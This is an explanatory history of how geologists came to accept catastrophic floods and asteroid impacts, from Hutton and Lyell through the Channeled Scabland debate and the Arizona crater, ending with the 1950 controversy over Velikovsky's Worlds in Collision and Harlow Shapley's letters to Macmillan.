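# The Velikovsky affair and the scientific acceptance of catastrophic asteroid impacts

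## Why geologists distrusted catastrophes

The Velikovsky affair was a dispute over how scientists treated the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky and his book *Worlds in Collision*, in which he claimed that Venus and Mars had nearly collided with Earth within the last 3,500 years. In 1950 some astronomers pressed the publisher, Macmillan, to drop the book. Thirty years later the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son the geologist Walter Alvarez and two chemists argued, from traces of a rare metal in rock, that an asteroid had struck Earth 66 million years ago and killed the dinosaurs. Velikovsky's theory never won acceptance, but most scientists came to accept that the asteroid impact had happened, and governments now fund searches for other asteroids and ways to deflect them.

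Velikovsky's theory and impact science both describe disasters from the sky, but they make different claims, so evidence for asteroid impacts does not vindicate him. Velikovsky said that planets had left their orbits and come close to Earth in the time of written records. Impact science is about asteroids and comets, which strike at intervals that depend on how many there are of each size, with small ones striking often and large ones very rarely. McCall, Grady and colleagues (1998), in a volume for the Geological Society of London, point to craters and meteorites as evidence of a constant bombardment, and to several techniques for estimating its rate.

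An asteroid is a rocky or metallic body, smaller than a planet, that orbits the Sun. A comet is an icy body that gives off gas and dust when it comes near the Sun. A meteorite is a piece of an asteroid or comet that survives the fall to the ground. A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of the world's species in a geologically short time. The K-Pg boundary is the 66-million-year-old level in the rocks that marks the end of the Cretaceous period and of all dinosaurs except birds. Older texts call it the K-T or C-T boundary.

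Geologists had reasons for distrusting stories of sudden destruction long before either theory appeared, and some of the reasons were good ones.

### Catastrophists and uniformitarians

Catastrophism is the view that sudden, violent events have done much to shape the Earth and its life. Its best-known early defender was the French anatomist Georges Cuvier, who saw that whole groups of fossil animals disappeared between one layer of rock and the next and concluded that abrupt upheavals had destroyed them. His 1812 monograph, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, did much to renew the controversy over how the Earth had changed. The leading catastrophists accepted a very old Earth and looked for natural causes, though later textbooks often wrongly portrayed them as defenders of Genesis.

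The Scottish geologist James Hutton (1726–1797) took the opposite view. He reasoned as if nature's operations were "equable and steady," a phrase quoted in the journal Inference. In his view, rain, rivers and the slow rise of land could account for all geological change, given enough time. Charles Lyell (1797–1875) turned this into a system in his *Principles of Geology*, published in three volumes from 1830 to 1833. Lyell had trained as a lawyer, and *Reexamining Lyell's Laws*, by the geologist Michael Rampino, compares the book to a legal brief, with examples picked to support a case.

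The Cambridge scholar William Whewell named the two camps in an 1832 review, as Romano (2015) recounts in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*. Whewell asked whether geological change had been, on a long average, uniform in intensity, or whether violent epochs had broken up long periods of calm. He called those who gave the first answer Uniformitarians and the others Catastrophists. Lyell opposed the idea of short convulsions that had altered the whole globe, but he was less rigid than the label "Uniformitarian" suggests. Romano notes that Lyell allowed for isolated disasters of the kind people still witness, such as great earthquakes.

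### Uniform laws and uniform rates

In 1965 the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that geologists were using "uniformitarianism" to mean two different things. Methodological uniformitarianism is the assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. Nobody can study the past without it. If water had once run uphill, for example, geologists could not draw conclusions from a buried river bed. Substantive uniformitarianism is the claim that geological processes have always worked at roughly steady rates, so large changes come only from small ones adding up. Gould thought this empirical claim was false and discouraged geologists from proposing other hypotheses even where the evidence called for them. He considered the assumption about laws sound but thought it no longer needed a special name, since every empirical science makes it.

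An asteroid impact violates only the assumption of steady rates, because it does in seconds what erosion could not do in ages. The asteroid falls under the same laws of gravity and motion as a dropped stone, and its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, whether it weighs a gram or a trillion tons. The process also continues today, since meteorites still fall. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made much the same point in an 1869 address, which *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow, 2026) quotes at length. Huxley said that a clock runs with perfect regularity, yet the same mechanism drives the hammer that strikes the hour, and a clockmaker could arrange for that hammer to set off a barrel of gunpowder at irregular times.

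Geologists could give up the assumption that geological processes run at steady rates without revising physics, but accepting *Worlds in Collision* meant revising physics too. Newton's gravitation offers no way for Venus to pass the Earth and then settle into its present orbit, so Velikovsky proposed that electromagnetic forces steer the planets.

Scholars disagree about how two such different ideas came to share a name. Gould later blamed Lyell, who he thought had used the assumption everyone accepted to smuggle in the doubtful one. Dresow, a philosopher and historian of geology, replies that Lyell's ablest readers were not fooled. Adam Sedgwick objected as early as 1831 that unchanging laws can produce very changeable results when matter combines in new ways. Roderick Murchison said he followed Lyell on the constancy of law, but insisted that much more intense causes had acted in the past.

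Dresow also disputes the familiar view that Lyell's ideas dominated geology for a century. The most influential theorist in the United States in the early twentieth century was Thomas Chamberlin, who held that the Earth was contracting and went through periodic upheavals. In 1929 the uniformitarian Edward Berry complained that this tradition was too firmly established for him to shake. In Dresow's account, Lyell's great revival began only in the 1940s. If this is right, loyalty to Lyell cannot fully explain why earlier American geologists paid so little attention to impacts.

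### Geology without meteorites

Geologists may also have distrusted catastrophes because of where they looked for causes. Ursula Marvin's *Impact, and Its Implications for Geology* traces this habit to Hutton, who held that geology should study the Earth and find all its answers there. He ruled out extraordinary events as explanations for common appearances, as well as "any powers not natural to the globe." Gould's two meanings do not cover this last restriction, which concerns where a cause comes from rather than how fast it acts. It allowed Chamberlin's upheavals, which came from inside the Earth, but excluded meteorites of any size.

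Marvin writes that the founding texts of geology and of the study of meteorites both appeared in the 1790s but drew different readers. Geologists studied the Earth and left meteorites, the Moon and the planets mostly to astronomers. Lyell wrote about geology for four decades but gave meteorites only a few paragraphs. Marvin thinks this was probably no accident, but she also offers a simpler explanation. All the meteorites that fell in his lifetime were small and barely marked the soil, so he had little reason to think they mattered to the Earth's history.

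The separation then helped to sustain itself. In 1873 the British astronomer Richard Proctor suggested that impacts had made some of the Moon's craters and basins. His critics replied that the Earth should then have such craters too, and that it obviously had none. Their inference was reasonable, but no scientist had yet investigated whether an impact might have made a crater on Earth. Grove Karl Gilbert was the first to do so, in Arizona in the early 1890s, and he did not find the evidence he wanted.

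Hutton's restriction survived even the great upheaval in twentieth-century geology, when geologists in the 1960s gave up fixed continents for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. The plates move slowly and are driven by internal forces, so Marvin considers the theory fully consistent with Hutton and the idea of collisions from space far more revolutionary. The writer Mike Davis similarly argued in New Left Review that plate tectonics had hardly disturbed the basic assumptions of earth science, whereas the comparative study of planets threatened them. In a quick survey of university catalogs, Marvin also found that students at most major American universities could still take a geology degree without learning what impacts do.

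### The Spokane Flood

Bretz's flood took some forty years to gain general acceptance, even though it required only ice and water and nothing from outer space. This makes it a useful case for separating prejudice from honest doubt.

The Channeled Scabland is a region of eastern Washington State where long tracts of bare black basalt, full of canyons, dry waterfalls and isolated buttes, run between hills of windblown silt. Geologists had generally explained its largest canyon, the Grand Coulee, as a temporary course of the Columbia River, which glacial ice had forced out of its valley. J Harlen Bretz of the University of Chicago thought an ordinary river could not explain the landscape. In 1923 he argued that a single enormous flood had filled the valleys and spilled over their sides. This would explain why the channels split and rejoined, crossed the high ground between valleys, and held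 great mounds of gravel resembling the bars on a river bed. Victor Baker (2008), in *The Spokane Flood debates*, observes that Bretz left the catastrophic flood out of his first paper that year and included it in his second, shortly after he had gained tenure and a seat on the editorial board of the journal that printed it.

Bretz then proposed a test of his hypothesis. The water from every channel must have drained into the Snake and Columbia valleys, so if those valleys showed no sign of a great flood, the hypothesis was wrong. He found signs of a flood there, and estimated that at Wallula Gateway, where all the floodwater had to converge, the water had stood more than 200 meters above the modern river. His colleague D. F. Higgins applied the Chezy equation, a standard formula that relates the speed of a current to the depth and slope of its channel, and calculated a speed of 10 meters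 per second and a flow of nearly two million cubic meters per second.

Bretz did not know where so much water had come from. He considered whether a brief, sharp warming had melted the ice sheet or a volcano had erupted beneath it, and by the end of 1926 he favored the eruption.

On January 12, 1927, the Geological Society of Washington devoted a whole meeting to his talk and to prepared replies from members of the audience, mostly from the US Geological Survey. W. C. Alden, who had never visited the area, objected to the amount of water and to the claim that all the channels had formed at about the same time. James Gilluly calculated that neither a warm spell nor a volcano could have produced such a flow. G. R. Mansfield doubted that floodwater could cut basalt so fast. Oscar Meinzer preferred a swollen Columbia that had cut the channels in stages. He knew that four spillways out of one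 basin had floors at nearly the same height, which suggested that water had poured through all of them at once, but he supposed that the river had cut them one at a time and that later ground movements had brought them level. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Legacy*, some geologists of the day called the meeting "a lynching."

Baker holds that Lyell's version of uniformitarianism had artificially limited what the critics would consider. The objections only partly support his view. Meinzer's appeal to shifting ground does look like an attempt to avoid a flood by almost any means. But Gilluly had found a real gap in Bretz's argument, and Bretz himself dropped both of his proposed sources for the water within two years.

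Joseph Pardee of the Geological Survey was at the meeting and could have offered a source for the flood. In 1910 he had described Glacial Lake Missoula, an ice age lake in western Montana that held about 2,000 cubic kilometers of water behind an ice dam, and in 1925 he had written to Bretz to suggest it as the source. At the meeting he made only a minor comment about loose rock on slopes. Bretz later suspected that Alden, who was Pardee's supervisor, had talked Pardee out of the flood explanation. In a 1922 memorandum, Alden warned against "premature publication" of Pardee's findings in the scablands, which is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Bretz had at first thought the lake too small and too recent, but he adopted it as the source in 1928.

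Geologists also had new reasons to be cautious about giant floods. Around 1930 Richard Foster Flint of Yale made part of his early reputation by showing that an eminent predecessor, James Dwight Dana, had been wrong to see evidence of an immense flood in the Connecticut valley. Flint then spent four field seasons in Washington State, and in 1938 he attributed the easternmost scablands to "leisurely streams with normal discharge." He argued that the gravel mounds there were remnants of terraces rather than bars, left behind as ordinary streams cut down through their own deposits.

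At a meeting in Seattle in 1940, Pardee described the evidence that decided the matter, ridges of coarse gravel on the floor of the vanished lake. They were shaped like the ripples on a sandy stream bed, but they were up to 15 meters high and up to 150 meters apart. He took them as a sign that the ice dam had failed suddenly and the lake had rushed out. He did not say where the water had gone, but members of the audience did. Pardee submitted the full paper only after he retired in 1941, so it did not have to pass Alden's review.

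Bretz returned to the scablands in 1952 with two colleagues, one of whom had the job of doubting every interpretation. By then, surveys for an irrigation project had produced detailed maps and fresh excavations, which revealed giant ripples on top of many of the gravel mounds, including one that Flint had described as a river terrace. Ripples like these form when a deep, fast current flows over gravel, not when a stream cuts down through old gravel. In a later profile, *J Harlen Bretz (1882–1981)*, Baker singles out the ripples as especially important in convincing skeptics. The theory also changed from one Spokane Flood to a series of Missoula Floods.

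Acceptance was slow even then. According to Famous Scientists' *J Harlen Bretz*, geologists who had finally visited the region sent him a telegram in 1965 that read "We are all now catastrophists," but Flint's 1971 textbook still gave the scablands a single sentence, which didn't mention a catastrophe. Meanwhile, geologists were finding evidence of similar floods elsewhere, and they have since documented them over much of the Earth (Baker, 2024, *Hypothesizing megaflooding 100 years ago*). Spacecraft pictures from the early 1970s also showed scabland-like terrain on Mars. In 1979 the Geological Society of America gave Bretz, then 97, its highest honor, the Penrose Medal. In his acceptance, he suggested that he might deserve credit for "reviving and demystifying legendary catastrophism."

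## Were craters made by volcanoes or by impacts? 1891 to 1970

In 1891, no geologist had seen a large meteorite hit the ground, and nobody had worked out what would happen if one did. That summer the mineralogist A. E. Foote told a scientific meeting in Washington about a round hole in the Arizona desert, roughly 1.2 kilometers wide and 180 meters deep, with lumps of metallic iron lying around it. The iron contained nickel and had the crystal structure typical of meteorites, so Foote concluded that it had fallen from the sky, but he did not explain the hole.

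Grove Karl Gilbert, the chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, had already been wondering what sort of scar a small "star" would leave if it struck the Earth. He suggested at the meeting that the largest piece of the meteorite shower had made the crater. He then devised two tests of the idea. The results of both counted against it, though geologists now agree that it was correct.

### Gilbert's two tests

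Gilbert's colleague Willard Johnson visited the crater first and proposed a rival explanation. He thought volcanic heat had probably turned underground water into steam, the steam had blown out the rock above it, and the iron had landed there by coincidence. Gilbert recalled in *The Origin of Hypotheses, Illustrated by the Discussion of a Topographic Problem* (1896) that he had thought this less likely than an impact when he set out. Observers had recorded 165 meteorite falls in the United States, and he put the odds against one of them coinciding with the crater by chance at 800 to one or more. He correctly added that this did not make an impact 800 times as probable as a steam explosion.

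The two explanations differed over what lay beneath the crater floor. A steam explosion only moves rock from the hole to the rim, so the two should have the same volume. A buried meteorite would fill part of the hole, leaving the rim larger than the hole. Using experiments with clay balls fired at a clay target, Gilbert estimated that the meteorite was probably about 460 meters wide, with nearly three-quarters of the volume of the hole. But after two weeks of surveying, he calculated that the hole and the rim had the same volume, 82 million cubic yards (about 63 million cubic meters).

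For the other test, Marcus Baker measured the Earth's magnetic field at stations along two lines that crossed at the crater, one of which ran more than five kilometers out onto the plain. A large mass of iron would have pulled the compass needle aside, but Baker found no variation beyond the error of his instruments. Trials beside iron cannon at the Washington Navy Yard showed how sensitive the instruments were. They would have detected an iron sphere 460 meters wide unless it lay at least 80 kilometers down.

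That left the steam explosion, which had good precedents. In 1888 steam had torn open the Japanese volcano Bandai without erupting lava, leaving a crater with nineteen times the volume of the one in Arizona. Hundreds of old volcanic vents lay within 80 kilometers of the Arizona crater, the nearest only 16 kilometers away. Gilbert also found a close match in Lonar, a crater in India that geologists then attributed to a volcanic explosion. Lonar, like the Arizona crater, later turned out to be an impact crater.

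Edwin Howell, who had handled much of the iron, pointed out to Gilbert that the lumps might have been embedded in a large stony body, like plums in a pudding. Such a body would hardly move a compass needle. Howell also suggested that the impact might have compressed the rock under the crater, which would undermine the comparison of volumes. Gilbert published both objections and granted that they reopened the question. But according to Marvin, other geologists widely accepted his arguments for a volcanic explosion as final, and only a few individuals studied impacts over the next half-century. She thinks that if Gilbert had found a buried meteorite, geologists around the world might have been looking for impact craters by 1900.

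### The energy of a falling body

Both tests assumed that most of the meteorite still existed in one piece, as Rosen notes in *Benchmarks* (2015). Gilbert did not know how much energy such a body carries. At 20 kilometers per second, each kilogram has a kinetic energy of ½ × (20,000)², or 2 × 10⁸ joules. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10⁶ joules, so the meteorite carries about 48 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. Heating a kilogram of iron until it vaporizes takes less than a twentieth of 2 × 10⁸ joules.

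The body also travels faster than a pressure wave can move through rock, so the rock ahead of it cannot move aside in time. Pressure builds into a shock wave, which squeezes and heats the rock and the body. When the pressure drops, much of the body melts or turns to vapor, and the shock wave then throws out a volume of rock far larger than the body.

The Arizona meteorite was only about 50 meters wide, according to *Asteroid impacts*, a chapter of a Stanford University course text. The crater is some 24 times as wide, whereas the clay balls had led Gilbert to expect a ratio of less than three. A 50-meter sphere has about a thousandth of the hole's volume, so his survey of the rim could not have detected it even if it had stayed whole. The magnetic test was better because Baker's instruments, judging by the trials at the Navy Yard, would have detected an iron sphere of that size several kilometers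 down. Gilbert therefore had good evidence that no such sphere was there, but he wrongly concluded that none had ever arrived.

Estimates of the impact's total energy still differ. The Stanford chapter gives about 15 megatons of TNT, and the Planetary Science Institute's *Barringer Impact Crater* gives about 2.5 megatons.

The explosion also explains the shape of craters, which had troubled Gilbert. By 1892 he had decided that impacts had made the lunar craters, partly from experiments he ran in his hotel room during a lecture tour. But bodies should hit the Moon at every angle, and a slanting impact ought to leave an oval crater, while nearly all lunar craters are round. In an explosion, the body releases its energy in a space much smaller than the final crater, and the shock wave spreads from there in all directions. This makes the crater round unless the body arrives at a very low angle.

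The Estonian astronomer Ernst Öpik worked this out in 1916, but he published it in Russian in a little-known journal, and hardly anybody read it (Koeberl, *Craters on the Moon from Galileo to Wegener*, 2001). The American physicist Herbert Ives reached a similar conclusion in 1919 from explosions he had observed during the First World War. Astronomers and physicists began to take notice only after the New Zealand astronomer Algernon Gifford set out the argument in English in 1924 and again in 1930.

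Alfred Wegener, better known for continental drift, experimented with impacts into gypsum powder and worked out how impacts could produce the central peaks and bright rays of lunar craters. In 1921 he argued that impacts had made those craters. Koeberl notes that Wegener, like Gilbert, was right but had no plausible physical mechanism.

### Barringer's search for iron

Daniel Barringer, a lawyer turned geologist, correctly believed that an impact had made the Arizona crater, but he was wrong about the meteorite. He heard of the crater in 1902, secured the mining rights within a year without having seen the land, and set up a company to dig out the iron.

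In 1905 Barringer presented his evidence in Philadelphia. The debris on the rim lay in reverse order, with the deepest rock on top, as it would if a blast had flipped the layers outward. Some of the sandstone had become a powder so fine that it left no grit between the teeth. Pieces of meteorite were mixed into the debris, and this was the strongest evidence against Gilbert's conclusion because it meant that the iron had arrived at the same time as the explosion. Gilbert never replied in public, probably partly because Barringer insulted him in most of his papers.

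Barringer kept drilling for a meteorite that he estimated at 10 million tons. TIME once reported that his miners had struck the main body of the meteor at a depth of 1,400 feet, but there was no such body. In 1928 he asked the astronomer Forest Moulton how large the meteorite had been. Moulton calculated that it had almost certainly weighed less than 500,000 tons and that most of it had vaporized. Barringer died of a heart attack a week after Moulton's final message. He and his backers had by then spent more than $600,000.

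His failure to find iron by drilling further convinced many geologists, who had not learned the physics of impacts, that no meteorite had made the crater. Astronomers and physicists who knew the work of Öpik and Gifford did not draw this conclusion, because they did not expect him to find much iron.

### The case for volcanoes

Koeberl finds it hard to blame the early supporters of the volcanic explanation, who were applying a process they understood. The English scientist Robert Hooke had tried both explanations in 1665. He dropped solid objects into wet clay and got holes like those on the Moon, but he rejected the comparison because he could not see where the falling bodies would come from. Astronomers then believed the space between the planets was empty, and no one discovered an asteroid until 1801.

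Volcanoes could also explain the craters' shapes. Many lunar craters have a mountain in the middle, and in 1874 the engineer James Nasmyth and the astronomer James Carpenter argued that a dying eruption would build such a mountain by dropping its last material close to the vent. The geologist James Dwight Dana had already compared the flat floors of other craters to boiling lakes of lava. When Ives proposed explosions instead, three prominent observatory directors replied in 1920 by defending the volcanic theory.

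In 1903 Nathaniel Shaler, a geologist at Harvard, used the history of life to argue that the Moon's craters were mostly volcanic. He wrote that a body ten miles across would have been enough to destroy all life on Earth, yet life had evidently continued without a break since before the Cambrian. He was right that bodies like those that struck the Moon should have struck the Earth too, but he overestimated the damage. A body of roughly that size struck the Earth 66 million years ago, and many species survived.

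The shape of lunar craters was also a problem for the volcanic theory. Most volcanoes on Earth have their craters at the top of a mountain, while the floor of a lunar crater usually lies below the surrounding plain. Defenders of the theory had to assume that volcanoes on the Moon behaved differently from most volcanoes on Earth.

On Earth, the dispute was about what geologists called cryptovolcanic structures. These are circular areas where the rock layers are broken and steeply tilted, although the layers around them lie flat for long distances. The center is often raised, but no lava has come up, which is why the name includes the Greek for "hidden." Walter Bucher, the leading American authority on them, attributed them to explosions of gas from deep in the crust. His best argument was that several lay along folds or other large structures in the crust, whereas meteorites should fall anywhere.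 The argument was reasonable, but it rested on few examples, and folds and faults are common enough that some craters would lie on them by chance.

Supporters of impact could not easily answer Bucher because of the accepted standard of proof. As French explains in *The importance of being cratered* (2004), until 1960 the only unambiguous sign of an impact was a meteorite found at the crater. Iron rusts and stone weathers, so only small, young craters could meet that standard. Any large, old impact crater was bound to remain classified as "cryptovolcanic."

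### Bomb craters, shatter cones and coesite

In *The Face of the Moon* (1949), the American astrophysicist Ralph Baldwin plotted depth against diameter for shell and bomb craters, known meteorite craters on Earth, and craters on the Moon. They all fell along a single smooth curve, with the larger craters shallower for their width. Baldwin concluded that one explosion had made each crater and that only meteorites could have supplied enough energy for the largest. The curve was strong evidence that explosions had made the lunar craters, but weaker evidence about what caused the explosions, since a sufficiently violent burst of gas might leave a hole of the same shape.

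The marine geologist Robert Dietz used shatter cones as evidence for impacts. These are cone-shaped fractures in rock, and their points face back toward the source of the shock. When geologists correct for later tilting of the rock layers, the cones in several cryptovolcanic structures point upward, so Dietz argued that the shock came from above rather than from a volcanic explosion below. He made this case in 1947 and again in 1959, but French recalls that most geologists still didn't accept it in 1960. Their doubt was partly reasonable, because nobody could say exactly how the cones formed, which is still poorly understood.

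Comparison with nuclear bomb craters settled the argument over the Arizona crater. In the late 1950s Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, was studying the crater for his doctorate at Princeton. He compared it with craters from shallow underground bomb tests in Nevada, especially one made by a 1.2-kiloton bomb in 1955. At both sites the bedrock inside the crater was shattered, and the layers of debris around the rim lay in the reverse of their original order. Barringer had described this pattern in Arizona half a century earlier, and Shoemaker could now match it to a crater with a known cause.

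Shoemaker also sent pieces of shocked sandstone to Edward Chao, a mineralogist at the Survey, who recognized coesite in them. Coesite has the same chemical formula as quartz but a denser structure. The chemist Loring Coes had first made it in a laboratory in 1953, and nobody had found it in nature. According to Crater Explorer's *Barringer Impact Crater*, coesite forms at pressures of two to three gigapascals, which occur about 70 to 100 kilometers underground. The Arizona sandstone had never been nearly that deep, and a steam explosion at the depth Johnson had proposed could not have produced that much pressure. Chao, Shoemaker and their colleague Beth Madsen announced the discovery in July 1960.

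Shoemaker and Chao then found coesite at the Ries, a basin about 24 kilometers wide in southern Germany that many geologists had considered volcanic. This was arguably more important than the Arizona result, because the Ries, unlike the Arizona crater, had no meteorites and so could never have been identified as an impact crater by the old test. Geologists now had a sign of impact that could last millions of years longer than the meteorite. They have since found coesite in a few rocks that slow movements of the crust carried down to great depths and back, but this process cannot explain coesite in rocks that have always stayed near the surface.

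More signs of impact soon followed. In 1962 Chao and others reported stishovite, an even denser form of quartz, and a little-noticed abstract described thin parallel bands inside quartz grains from the Clearwater Lakes in Canada. Later work established that in nature only the shock of an impact produces these bands. Grains with these bands are called shocked quartz, and they became important in the dispute over the extinction of the dinosaurs.

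Bucher was not convinced. In 1963 the *American Journal of Science* printed his case for an internal origin alongside Dietz's case for impacts. But geologists could now examine rocks from the disputed structures under a microscope, and they found shock damage in one after another. By French's count, the number of known impact structures rose from 15 to 50 between 1960 and 1968. Before 1960, almost all debate about Sudbury in Canada and Vredefort in South Africa, which are about 250 and 300 kilometers across, had concerned forces inside the Earth. After considerable controversy, geologists accepted an impact origin for these structures too.

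### The Apollo samples and the count of craters

The origin of the Moon's craters was settled a little later. Shoemaker used what he had learned from mapping the Arizona crater to map the lunar surface, and in 1967 he lectured to Apollo astronauts at the crater's rim. Yet in 1965 the British astronomer Gilbert Fielder still wrote of "strong evidence" that volcanism had shaped the Moon's craters, and much of the planning for the early landings assumed that it had. The first samples, which Apollo 11 brought back in 1969, contained clear signs of shock. The dark plains that fill the largest basins are solidified lava from volcanic eruptions, but impacts had dug the basins and nearly all the craters.

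Most geologists who worked on the Earth took little notice. French points out that plate tectonics was occupying almost the whole profession in the same decade. Koeberl adds that by 1980, when the asteroid explanation for the dinosaurs' extinction appeared, astronomers had accepted that the Earth must have suffered many impacts, but the idea was not widely accepted, or even known, among geologists. The small number of craters on Earth still counted against it, although erosion, sediment and moving plates have destroyed or hidden most of the craters that formed. Chicago's O'Hare Airport, for example, stands above a buried crater eight kilometers wide.

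When French began his doctorate in 1960, geologists recognized only about a dozen impact structures, all less than four kilometers across. By 1980 the total had reached nearly 100. Kenkmann's *The terrestrial impact crater record* (2021) reviewed 198 confirmed structures and 10 awaiting final confirmation. A 2022 review, *Impact Earth*, listed 188 with evidence of shock and 13 without it. The totals differ partly because researchers have not always agreed on what counts as proof.

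A committee of the Meteoritical Society has tried to set a standard for confirming impact craters. Cavosie, Alwmark and colleagues (2026), in *Impact-diagnostic criteria for use in confirming a meteorite impact origin*, accept shock damage that only an impact could cause, meteorites that match the site in place and age, or chemical traces of a meteorite in the melted or broken rock. The committee has yet to publish its own list of craters. A round outline alone is not enough to confirm an impact. Researchers had long suspected that an impact made a ring-shaped formation in Venezuela, but *Revisiting a historically suspected impact structure in the Venezuelan Guiana Shield* (2026) attributes it to magma that rose along a circular fracture.

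Geologists estimate that hundreds of impact structures remain undiscovered (Cowing, 2026, *An Accidental Impact Crater Discovery*). In late 2023 an amateur astronomer, Joël Lapointe, noticed a strange pit in Quebec while planning a trip on Google Maps. Researchers later confirmed that a meteorite had made it (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Pit found by Quebecer confirmed to be a 390-million-years-old meteorite impact crater*).

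## Worlds in Collision and the pressure on Macmillan, 1950

In 1950, ten years before geologists found coesite at the Arizona crater, the New York publisher Macmillan released *Worlds in Collision*, a book about much larger collisions. Its author, Immanuel Velikovsky (1895–1979), was a doctor, not a geologist or astronomer. He came from a wealthy Jewish family in Vitebsk, now in Belarus, and took his medical degree in Moscow in 1921. In Berlin he published a series of papers by Jewish scholars and persuaded Albert Einstein to edit the volume on mathematics and physics. From 1924 he lived in Palestine, working first as a general practitioner and later as a psychoanalyst.

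*Minds in Chaos*, by Velikovsky's supporter Juergens, gives the fullest account of what followed. It needs checking against the surviving letters and against Michael Gordin's 2012 book on the affair. Gordin, a Princeton historian, went through Velikovsky's own papers for the book.

### Myths as records of events

In 1939 Velikovsky brought his family to New York for a sabbatical. He wanted to answer *Moses and Monotheism*, in which Sigmund Freud had argued that Moses was an Egyptian. The next spring, shortly before he was due to go home, he began to wonder whether the biblical accounts of the plagues of Egypt, the parting of the sea, and the smoke and fire of Mount Sinai all described one natural catastrophe. If they did, the Egyptians should have recorded it too. He thought he had found their record in the Ipuwer papyrus, a lament over the collapse of the Egyptian state.

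The papyrus seemed to describe the end of Egypt's Middle Kingdom, which historians put in the eighteenth century BC, too early for the Exodus by Hebrew chronology. Velikovsky decided that historians had counted some dynasties twice, making the Egyptian chronology more than five centuries too long.

That fall he found similar disasters in the literature of ancient Mexico, then searched Chinese, Indian, Mesopotamian and other traditions. Gordin explained Velikovsky's reasoning in an interview, Point of Inquiry's *Michael Gordin* (2012). Peoples all over the world told of fire from heaven, floods and earthquakes, so Velikovsky supposed that they had all witnessed the same event, which must have come from the sky for everyone to see it at once. He thought people no longer read the stories as history because the trauma had caused collective amnesia.

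This argument works only if the stories describe the same moment. Floods and earthquakes happen in most parts of the world, so many peoples would have stories about them without ever sharing a disaster. Few myths are dated, and where dates existed and disagreed, as in Egypt, Velikovsky changed the chronology. He was equally ready to change the physics. In Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsy* (2022), the historian William Ashworth summarizes his view that if ancient texts contained the evidence, physics would have to accommodate it.

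In Velikovsky's account, Jupiter ejected a huge comet. According to Juergens, Velikovsky said only that this happened some time before the Exodus, though many summaries date it to about 1500 BC. Around 1500 BC the comet came close to the Earth, which passed through its tail. Gases from the tail turned into petroleum, which rained down, and into carbohydrates, which the Israelites ate as manna. The Earth's axis tilted and its rotation was disturbed. A second approach about fifty years later explained the passage in the Book of Joshua in which the sun stands still. Velikovsky thought the Earth might have stopped turning, but also suggested that a tilt of the axis could have produced the same effect.

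In Velikovsky's account, the comet later disturbed the orbit of Mars, lost its tail and became the planet Venus. Mars then made close approaches to the Earth in the eighth and seventh centuries BC. The Nation's *From Visionary to the Fringe*, an essay on Gordin's book, dates them between 747 and 697 BC, while a summary by the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones, which Juergens quotes, places a near-collision between Mars and the Earth in 687 BC. Velikovsky believed these encounters lengthened the year from 360 days to 365¼.

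### The approach to Harlow Shapley

According to The Nation, Velikovsky visited the National Academy of Sciences in Washington in November 1942 and asked its executive secretary to file a nine-page summary of his theory, so that he could later prove he had thought of it first. The secretary refused and suggested that he present it at a public meeting.

In April 1946 Velikovsky approached Harlow Shapley, the director of the Harvard College Observatory, in a New York hotel. The two sides later gave different accounts of what he wanted. Juergens writes that he asked for a search of the spectrum of Venus for hydrocarbons, the compounds that make up petroleum. If Venus had been a comet of the kind he described, its atmosphere should contain them. Shapley objected that the theory contradicted gravitation, but he agreed to consider the search if a scholar of known reputation first read the manuscript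 and recommended it. Horace Kallen, a dean at the New School for Social Research who already knew the work, then wrote to urge the search. Shapley turned him down, saying that if Velikovsky was right, "the rest of us are crazy," and named two other astronomers who might help. Both told Velikovsky that the spectrum of Venus showed no hydrocarbons, but he left the prediction in his book.

In 1950 Shapley recalled that Velikovsky had come for an endorsement. Shapley did not mention a test. He remembered Velikovsky as charming, and said he had tried to convince him that stopping the Earth so suddenly would have wrecked all life on its surface. If Juergens's version is right, Velikovsky had more or less met Shapley's condition, and Shapley still refused to help. But Shapley had also given him a scientific reason for the refusal, four years before anyone could have accused Shapley of protecting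 a textbook market.

Several publishers rejected the manuscript before James Putnam, an editor of general books at Macmillan, saw possibilities in it. Macmillan signed a provisional contract in May 1947 and a final one a year later, after outside readers had recommended publication. One of the readers was John O'Neill, the *New York Herald Tribune*'s science editor. Another was Gordon Atwater, who headed the astronomy department at the American Museum of Natural History and was also curator of its Hayden Planetarium.

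Most people first heard of the theory in January 1950, when *Harper's Magazine* published "The Day the Sun Stood Still," a summary by one of its editors, Eric Larrabee. The issue sold out within days, and newspapers reprinted the article in full. *Reader's Digest* followed with a version that stressed how well the theory agreed with the Old Testament. Velikovsky threatened to publicly disown a third version, for *Collier's*, unless the magazine revised it.

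### Shapley's letters and Macmillan's outside readers

On January 18, Shapley (1950) wrote to Macmillan that he was greatly relieved to hear a rumor that the firm might not publish the book. He said that what the firm published was "of course no affair of mine," but that he and some other scientists, including the president of Harvard, were astonished that a house famous for its science books would venture into "the Black Arts" without careful refereeing.

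Putnam (1950) replied that the rumor was unfounded. He said Macmillan was presenting the book "not as a scientific publication" but as a theory that scholars in several sciences should know about, and that he would send Shapley a copy, probably in early March.

Shapley's answer of January 25 comes closest to a threat in the surviving correspondence. Unless Putnam could assure him that Macmillan had often done such things without damage, Shapley wrote, publication "must cut me off from the Macmillan Company. But this is a triviality." Juergens reports that Shapley would cut off relations, but leaves out the condition and the sentence about triviality. Shapley also said a colleague was writing a commentary on Larrabee's article, and asked for proofs of the book so that the colleague could discuss Velikovsky instead of Larrabee.

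Shapley was speaking only for himself and did not mention textbooks or what Harvard would buy. But he was one of the best-known astronomers in the country, and a week earlier he had told the same firm that Harvard's president shared his astonishment. A publisher that depended on selling textbooks to universities could reasonably read his comments as a warning.

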